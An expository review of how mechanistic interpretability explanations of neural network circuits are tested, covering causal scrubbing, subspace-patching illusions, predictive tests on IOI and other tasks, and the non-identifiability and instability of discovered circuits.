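Another weakness is that causal scrubbing only tests which inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. If two features always occur together in the data, they permit the same swaps, so the test can't show which one a component detects. Suppose that in every toy input the first number is above 3 exactly when the third is even. Then a researcher who said that A′ checks whether the third number is even would predict the same interchangeable activations of A as one who said it checks whether the first is above 3. The method also can't test a swap if the data contain no suitable second input.

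Scheurer and colleagues add that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between explanations that have the same input-output map. This is true when an explanation treats a whole computation as a single node. A node described only as "sort the list" fits a network that runs either quicksort or merge sort. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that the limitation disappears once the explanation has several nodes. An explanation that spelled out the steps of quicksort would fail on a network that used merge sort, because the intermediate results would differ.

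But causal scrubbing also lets researchers replace the network's graph with any other that gives the same output on every input. This freedom is often useful, for instance to split a head's output into an important part and a remainder. In the extreme, though, researchers could redraw the network as a table that lists the answer to every input, and explaining the table would not show how the network gets its answers. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

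### Searching for where a variable is stored

Interchange interventions are difficult in practice because researchers must know where to intervene. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that they may miss a real structure if they test the wrong locations. A variable may also be spread over many neurons, so no single neuron is the right place. Researchers therefore often use training to search for a direction in activation space, then swap only the part of the activation that lies along it. This search makes a real match easier to find, but it also makes a false match more likely.

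*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. In a simple example, an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the feature under study, but it has no effect on later layers. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0 on real inputs, so this pathway is dormant. Neither number contributes to the behaviour, which another part of the network produces.

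Now suppose the search settles on the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Written as a formula, with v as the unit vector along the diagonal, the swap gives:

$$(-1, 0) + \big[v \cdot (1,0) - v \cdot (-1,0)\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1)$$

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the feature had changed. The swap has used information that the network ignores to switch on a pathway that the network doesn't use, but a researcher might conclude that the network stores the feature along the diagonal. We can expose the problem here by removing the ignored part of the direction and repeating the swap. Only the second number remains, and because it is 0 in both activations, the swap has no effect.

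Makelov and colleagues found this effect in real language models, on the IOI task and on factual recall. They did not conclude that researchers should give up patching along directions, and they presented a successful case from IOI, where the earlier circuit analysis gave independent reasons to expect the feature in a particular place.

In a reply to the paper, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that its definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about how often the problem occurs and what to call it, but the toy calculation holds either way. A change in the output shows that the swap can control the behaviour, but researchers need further evidence that the network normally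 uses the same route.

The search becomes even more permissive if it can use non-linear maps as well as straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, essentially any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same answers. Their main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that some activation at each layer can lead to each possible output.

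The assumption that different inputs produce different activations in a layer is important because it lets a flexible enough map identify the input from its activation and give the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After an intervention, the map can output whichever activation leads to the required answer. The map can then supply the algorithm's intermediate steps itself, even if the network never computes them.

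Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task at all. They trained non-linear maps for language models whose weights were still random, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI. Since a network with no IOI algorithm can get a perfect score with a map this flexible, that score has a likelihood ratio close to one.

One natural response is to restrict the map. Most studies already use linear maps, on the theory that networks represent features as directions. Sutter and colleagues accept that causal abstraction can be informative under an assumption like this, but point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't include it. If the assumption is wrong for a particular network, a linear search could miss the algorithm the network runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational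 Explanation*, tie the question to generalisation and prediction, which suggests fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others of a different kind. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, and count only the accuracy that the trained network adds as evidence for the explanation.

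## Testing an explanation by what it predicts

When researchers fit a map on some inputs and test it on others, they check whether it predicts results it was not fitted to. Any explanation of a circuit should likewise predict what happens with inputs or interventions that nobody has tried yet, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims in the field, and making such predictions is a direct way to make a claim falsifiable.

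A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original prompts, because researchers may have chosen the explanation for its fit. Suppose they consider 20 wrong explanations, and each has an independent 10% chance of fitting the original results by luck. The chance that at least one fits is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Even if every candidate is wrong, the researchers will probably find one that fits, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1. Suppose they then derive a new prediction from that explanation, one that a wrong explanation would get right 10% of the time and a correct one 90%. They are now testing only one explanation, so the earlier search gives it no advantage. If the prediction succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 9.

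Predicting a result before seeing it matters only because the result then can't have shaped the explanation. A successful prediction is still weak evidence for an explanation if rival explanations predict the same result.

### IOI prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small usually still picks the right name when both names occur twice, although the published algorithm should fail on such sentences. But they tested these sentences only on the full network, not on the circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested them on both in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

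The researchers made two variants of the usual sentence about John giving Mary a drink. The first, DoubleIO, inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. The second, TripleIO, also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times and John twice. If the network suppressed whichever name occurred most often, it would answer "John" on TripleIO. The researchers generated 200 prompts of each type and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

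| Prompts | Full network | Original circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (90% of network) | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The network did worse on the variants but still favoured the right name. A logit difference of 2.12 means that the right name gets about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The circuit's result is more puzzling. The prompts were designed to make the circuit fail, but it chose the right name almost every time, and on TripleIO its logit difference was more than twice the network's.

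Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits. In the original sentences, only the second "John" repeats an earlier name, so the circuit includes paths into the Duplicate Token Heads from that position and leaves out those from other positions. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with average values, which on a DoubleIO prompt removes the information that "Mary" has also occurred before. The remaining heads receive information only about John's repetition and suppress "John", which leaves "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject.

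The attention patterns support this account. In the full network, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, head 8.6, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Two other S-Inhibition Heads mostly attend to "John" even in the full network, which may help explain why the network still does fairly well.

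They then looked for circuits that match the network on the new prompts. Repeating the original search gave the same 26 heads. For DoubleIO, they added 10 edges that carry information from the second "Mary" into the Duplicate Token Heads and the heads that work with them. For TripleIO, they added 10 more edges from the third "Mary". Restoring paths from other words in the DoubleIO prompts made the match worse.

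Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the components, since every head reappears and at least 85% of each new circuit's edges come from the old one. The explanation did much less well, because it predicted a failure that didn't happen and gave no rule for choosing between two repeated names. The scores for the revised circuits are also only moderately convincing. On DoubleIO, the logit difference went from 29% above the network's to 23% below it, which is only slightly closer. The case for the revision rests more on the attention patterns and on patching experiments that show the new paths affect the output.

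Nainani and colleagues also looked for where the network determines which repeated name to suppress. Both the network and the revised circuit did better when Mary came before John in the sentence. Head 2.2 attends mostly to whatever follows the first of the two names, so they propose it as the main point where the network treats the names differently. They found this pattern on the same prompts the proposal is meant to explain, and they leave a more detailed study to later work. A good next test would be to use the proposal to predict results on another set of sentences.

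*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) varies the prompts less drastically and traces a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that a model answers correctly. The circuits vary substantially but cluster by prompt format. The paper also studies IOI in several languages in mGPT, a multilingual model, and reports that some signals are shared between languages while others are specific to one. These results can be consistent with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the same heads recur, because the same heads can pass different signals to one another. But they suggest that a single circuit diagram for IOI averages over several ways of doing the task, so predictions about an untested sentence format are riskier than they look from the diagram.

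### One attention head across ordinary text

Some heads in the IOI circuit lower the correct name's score, so they seem to work against the task when studied only on IOI sentences. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, on a broad sample of ordinary text and found a more sensible role for it.

This role, called copy suppression, has three steps. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to that word, then lowers its score. For example, earlier layers may predict "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In IOI, other heads have already raised the score of "Mary" by copying it from the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers that score. It does this whether or not the copied word is correct.

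McDougall and colleagues tested this account on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They took the 5% of predictions that the head affected most and sampled from those it improved. In 80% of the sample, the text met conditions for all three steps. They also examined the head's weights. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For about 96%, the query that forms when the model is predicting a token matches that token's key better than any other key.

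The strictest test removes everything the head does *except* copy suppression. At each position, McDougall and colleagues kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the token being attended to. Then they measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They compared this with the movement when they replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with an average:

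$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

For example, if replacing the head's output with its average changes the predictions by 0.100, and the reduced version changes them by only 0.023, copy suppression explains 77% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

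This result is a better guide to what the head does than its label in the IOI circuit, because nobody chose the text to suit the explanation. But the explanation still leaves 23% of the effect unaccounted for, and the 77% is generous because the test keeps the head's actual attention to the selected tokens, so the explanation doesn't have to predict how strongly the head attends to each one. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be. When they tried a stricter test that also restricted the information used to form the head's queries, they recovered less of the effect. The measure also leaves out the head's effects through later components, although they found that most of the head's effect on the loss is direct.

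The account also helps explain why ablating the Name Mover Heads weakens the correct name less than we'd expect, an effect that looks like self-repair. Without those heads, nothing copies "Mary" as strongly, so the suppressing heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that head 10.7 and a similar head account for 39% of the self-repair in this experiment. Researchers already knew about the self-repair, so the account didn't predict it in advance, but this is still a useful check because an explanation based on general text could easily have failed to fit the IOI results.

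### Writing the weights by hand

An explanation can also predict weights. If researchers know how a group of neurons works, they should be able to write weights that do the same job without copying the trained ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier.

The curve detectors are ten neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. According to the explanation, the earliest layers detect small edges, later layers join these into lines and slight curves, and the final stage combines those that lie along a larger curve. Each detector is roughly a rotated copy of the others, so explaining one explains most of the rest. This keeps the explanation short even though the circuit has about 50,000 weights.

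Cammarata and colleagues built a small network by hand from these ideas, then showed artificial images of curves to both it and the trained network. Across a range of orientations and radii, the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did.

Writing the weights is demanding because it exposes vague explanations. Nobody can run "combines lines into curves" until they have decided which lines count and by how much. The result shows that the proposed algorithm *can* detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from the same trained weights that the researchers used to work out the algorithm.

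The artificial curves are also the easiest test of the explanation, because they contain curves and little else. The hand-written detectors handled varied colours and textures less well than the natural ones do. The explanation therefore captures the main idea but leaves out some of what the trained weights do.

A stricter reconstruction test replaces the natural neurons with the hand-written ones and compares the effect on the rest of the network with the effect of ablation. Suppose InceptionV1 classifies 70% of some images correctly, 60% with its curve detectors ablated, and 67% with the hand-written ones in their place. The reconstruction has restored seven of the ten lost percentage points. We would need more evidence to attribute the other three to errors about curves, because later layers may also use information about colour or texture that the natural neurons carry. If the ablation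 had lowered accuracy by only half a point, even a full recovery would be weak evidence.

The test also doesn't check the choice of neurons. Later researchers decomposed InceptionV1's activations into directions instead of single neurons, and found curve detectors missing from the original family. Even a perfect copy of all ten neurons would therefore not fully explain how the network detects curves.

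### Failures predicted from sparse circuits

Predicting a mistake can be especially informative, because researchers who know only what a network is supposed to do have no reason to expect that particular mistake. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made such predictions about small transformers that they had trained on Python code to have simple circuits. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They began with dense networks and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers have fewer paths to trace.

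The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that met a fixed target loss when every other component was frozen at its average value over the training data. At the same accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks of similar overall ability. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the network running severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

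The clearest example decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The nodes are much smaller than the attention heads in the IOI circuit, and include single neurons and single channels within a head. The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
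2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, its query is roughly constant, so it attends to the opening mark wherever that is.
3. The head copies the type of the mark to the final position, and this determines which closing mark the network predicts.

Gao and colleagues say they are confident that the network closes strings this way on their task. They are only "reasonably confident" about a second circuit, which decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, but that circuit led to the more interesting test.

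The bracket circuit has to detect whether the list is nested, as in a list of lists. An attention channel is active at every opening bracket, and one head takes the *average* of this signal over all earlier tokens as a measure of nesting depth. A second head acts as a threshold, and the network predicts a double closing bracket only if the average is high enough.

Counting brackets by averaging should fail in two situations. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. If the threshold lies between these values, the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An unmatched opening bracket earlier in the code should cause the opposite error, because it raises the average and can make a flat list look nested.

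Both failures occurred. Gao and colleagues got the network to close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra brackets in a code comment. They also got the unpruned network to close nested lists with only one bracket by making the lists longer. The failures on long lists closely followed the strength of the depth signal in the channel they had identified.

Some parts of this result are stronger evidence than others. Long inputs and misleading comments might confuse many networks, whatever algorithm they use. The direction of the errors is more specific to the proposed algorithm, and their link to one channel's activation is more specific still. A network that counted opening and closing brackets exactly would not make these mistakes. The long-list failure also occurred in dense networks of similar ability, so it isn't unique to sparse training. This suggests the dense networks may use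 a similar average, but another algorithm could have the same weakness.

Even so, Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. The circuits still work on some tasks, but not all, when supposedly equivalent activations are swapped. Early tests that resampled the irrelevant components were also much harder to pass than tests that froze them at their averages. They argue that using the weaker test does little harm, partly because ablating the circuit itself also destroys performance, but they accept that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing.

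Gao and colleagues also chose favourable examples. They picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect to use this method to fully interpret the most capable models.

Researchers have a preliminary way to apply results from sparse networks to an existing dense network. They train a sparse network alongside the dense one, together with maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense network. The dense network then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change on another task had a smaller effect. These are successful predictions about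 the dense network, but some agreement is unsurprising because the training had already encouraged the two networks to work with each other's activations.

### Attribution graphs and the original model

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, apply circuit analysis to language models already in use. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers that represents the layers' computation with features, units that ideally each respond to one recognisable concept. For a single prompt, the graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

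The graph describes a model with some parts replaced, so a hypothesis drawn from it needs a test in the original model. *mech interp*, a personal wiki on the subject, describes one such test by Anthropic's researchers. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph indicated that a feature for Texas led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature's activation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

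This is a good prediction because it specifies a particular answer. If the model simply associated Dallas with Austin, or if the feature had nothing to do with states, the swap would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". The result supports the claim that the model can use a representation of the state to find its capital. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that route, and no evidence about steps the graph leaves out.

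Those omissions can be large. Gao and colleagues point out that attribution graphs do not fully explain attention patterns. A graph can show that a head carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt without showing why the head attended to "Dallas". They say later work has made progress on this but usually doesn't produce simple circuits, because the attention computation is spread over many heads. They also warn that circuits built from such substitutes may partly reflect how researchers chose to simplify the model. Gao and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but further experiments could confirm or refute these specific limitations.

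They also object that the connections between features are noisy when researchers describe them for all prompts at once, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean graph. We therefore can't tell from the Dallas graph alone how the model will find the capital of the state containing Oakland. It may use the same steps, but researchers would have to test that on other cities and other wordings of the question.

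## Why several explanations can pass the same tests

A test can rule out an explanation that predicts the wrong answer or the wrong effect of a swap, but sometimes several explanations that contradict one another all pass. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for each of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to circuit analysis. If more than one explanation of a behaviour can meet the field's criteria, the criteria do not identify the explanation, a problem called non-identifiability.

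Two explanations can differ without conflicting. "The network sorts the list" and "the network runs quicksort" can both be true, because the second only adds detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit is always a faithful but useless interpretation of itself, so interpretations can't be unique if the level of detail can vary. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

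### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either check succeeds. Both algorithms produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

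Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A neuron can have several readings because researchers have to decide which of its activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we set it between 1 and 2. Both readings are consistent as long as the gates in later layers still produce the right outputs, which is possible when other neurons supply the information that one of the readings leaves out.

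They also searched in the other direction, starting with the two XOR algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Two researchers testing different algorithms could therefore both have reported a perfect score.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on various logic functions and found more explanations in the larger ones. As hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit figures are also underestimates, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Training a network on several functions at once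 reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

These totals exaggerate the variety, since two explanations can count as incompatible even if they differ in a single gate. The tests were also easy in one respect, because a circuit only had to get XOR's four input combinations right, with a little noise added. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

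Although nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that some very different ones must produce nearly the same final vector. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference between these vectors doesn't change the prediction. The proof doesn't show that the network relies on each of these circuits.

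*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests the idea on a smaller scale, in language models from three families, by trying every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Which tests remove candidates

Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two redundant nodes, much like heads A and B in the three-head network. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If ablated nodes are set to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, even though the network uses both nodes, and does not decide between {A} and {B}.

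We can tell these circuits apart by intervening on single nodes. If we set A to 0 when the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit {A} outputs 0, so we can reject it. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still outputs 0 because it doesn't contain A, so we can reject that too. Only {A, B} gives the same outputs as the network under both interventions.

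*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a LessWrong series that enumerates the subcircuits of a small XOR network, reports a similar result. Several candidate subcircuits got perfect scores for sufficiency, meaning that their activations restored the right answer in a run on another input. Several also got perfect scores for necessity, meaning that replacing their activations destroyed the answer. Only swapping activations outside the candidates distinguished between them. One set of neurons scored highest on both tests of this kind, which checked whether the rest of the network failed to restore the answer without the candidate and whether the answer survived when the rest was corrupted.

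That settled which neurons to include but not which connections. Different sets of connections among the same neurons got identical scores on all four tests. This is one tiny network, but like the two-node example, it suggests that researchers should spend more effort testing what they left out of a circuit.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

Researchers studying a language model usually run one search and report one circuit. The search typically estimates how much each edge matters on each prompt, averages the estimates, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. An edge close to the cut-off can drop out when a few prompts change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats a circuit as a statistical estimate and examines how much it varies.

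The study covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B on IOI, the greater-than task, and subject-verb agreement, which requires a verb to match its noun in number. It repeated the circuit search on 100 datasets drawn from the original prompts, each with some prompts repeated and others missing. It also tested new datasets of the same general kind and reworded prompts.

They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit's output differs from the full network's.

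| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts resampled | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Prompts reworded | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The last row leaves out subject-verb agreement, because the researchers did not reword those prompts.

The search settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task in one of the Llama models, six of the seven settings gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but those circuits' overlap with a median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. A researcher who looked only at the error would have no reason to choose one circuit over another.

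Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the fast approximations that most searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

The researchers warn that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since more prompts or better estimates might reduce the instability. Many of the circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On IOI, the circuits from the same Llama model had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Differences between such poor circuits may reflect the search more than the model. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100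 resampled datasets.

### Thousands of analyses of one task

Miller and colleagues had shown that the choice of ablation can change a circuit's score a lot. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied that choice and six others, including the search method, the metric, the size threshold and the prompts, taking all the options from published implementations. Mahale was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if two competent analysts would write contradictory ones.

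The study is a single-author preprint about one task in one model, IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings, but one search method crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score, so 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the computation is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). The two most common claims were "early layers, distributed" (41% of the total) and "late layers, sparse" (28%).

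Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses chosen at random lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here N is the number of analyses and n꜀ is the number that lead to claim c. Suppose ten analysts split 4, 3 and 3 between three claims. If we count each pair in both orders, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, and 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24 of them agree. The flip rate is 1 − 24/90, or 0.73. Mahale found almost the same rate, with 73.2% of pairs disagreeing. The median overlap between the circuits was only 4% of their edges.

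But much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the searches did find something about the network. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component and so always leads to the same claim, which makes random circuits appear more consistent than the discovered ones, at 67.7%, if we ignore size.

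The 27.5% figure averages over circuit sizes with very different rates of disagreement. Between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed at each size up to 2,000 edges, but none did at 5,000 or 10,000 edges, where every circuit led to the same claim. Someone who wants a circuit small enough to understand should therefore expect a disagreement rate above 27.5%.

Standardising only one choice would not solve the problem. Standardising the metric helped most, but the flip rate was still 59.4% across all sizes. Standardising any other choice lowered the rate by at most about three percentage points.

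The flip rate gives every successful combination equal weight, whereas analysts probably favour some settings. One metric also accounts for 52% of the results, because most circuits failed the other three. The claims are about where the computation happens, not which algorithm the network runs, so two analysts could disagree about early and late layers but agree that the network suppresses the repeated name. Mahale's results are therefore evidence against trusting a circuit's location from one analysis, but they provide much less evidence about whether the published IOI algorithm is right.

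### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits can look different because the network has redundant connections and each search happened to keep different ones. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which used a copying task. The model reads a sequence of random words, then sees the beginning again and has to predict the word that came next the first time.

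The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the model's training data, plus a mixed control. Searching for circuits three times for each of these five conditions in five models gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and only slightly higher, 0.385, for circuits from the same band.

The edges that seemed specific to one band helped with all of them. When these edges were added to a shared core, accuracy on other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the edges' own band, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between bands.

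To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and answering from memory. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. In their main result, the researchers could still have missed differences in token positions or in features inside components, because their circuits did not specify either.

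Mahale replies that if the IOI circuits were equivalent, they would be right and wrong on the same prompts. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement.

This is less decisive than it looks because the smallest circuits got only about half the prompts right, as we would expect from guessing between two names. Circuits that guess will disagree whatever the network does. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the larger circuits, whose accuracy reached 95%, and that is harder to explain by poor performance.

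The search method may matter too. Mahale relied on fast approximations, as did Méloux, Portet and Peyrard. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a slower search and reported that it recovered 79% to 99% of the accuracy in their larger models, while one of the fast methods recovered only 2% to 15% at similar circuit sizes. The evidence therefore supports equivalence well for good circuits found with one method on a simple copying task, but researchers need to test for it when the methods differ.

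Overlap can also be misleadingly high. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two versions of a transformer that predicts the next step of a formal proof, a dense version and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. Their ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the program broke the ties the same way each time. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap between top heads fell sharply.

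### Is it enough to predict and control?

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss in their study of tiny networks, an explanation only needs to predict what the network will do and let us control it. They note that Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended their search for directions partly on these grounds. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

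The comparison with physics holds only if the competing explanations lead to the same predictions about everything we might want to do. In the two-node example, the circuit {A} predicts the output for every input, but disabling A wouldn't switch the behaviour off, because B would still be working. A researcher can therefore use any of the three circuits to predict outputs, but needs {A, B} to intervene.

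The pragmatic view is therefore reasonable if researchers specify which inputs and interventions the explanation has to cover. It doesn't justify extending an explanation to cases where untested alternatives predict different results.

### Choosing between the survivors

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest remaining explanation could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different account. In the two-node example, the smallest circuits are the ones that omit half of what the network does, so preferring simplicity makes more sense after a circuit has passed tests of what it leaves out.

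We also can't always rely on the circuit with the best faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits known circuits to make pairs of equal size, and finds pairs in which the circuit that reproduces the intact network's behaviour less well gets the better score.

Researchers can also combine the results of several searches instead of choosing one. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard propose reporting a probability distribution over circuits, so that readers can see which parts are uncertain. These methods address noise in the search, but researchers can't use them to choose between two algorithms that fit the same circuit.

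In an earlier study, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter forms of causal abstraction, which require researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify anything they exclude. Even then, researchers have to restrict the map between algorithm and network, because Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm to a network.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a broader list of criteria from the philosophy of science. They call these criteria explanatory virtues and argue that an explanation with them is more likely to be true. Their list includes fitting the data, making precise predictions, connecting separate observations, and appealing to general laws. They consider simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

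Researchers can measure an explanation's simplicity by, for example, the number of entities it proposes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, so researchers need to say which one they are using.

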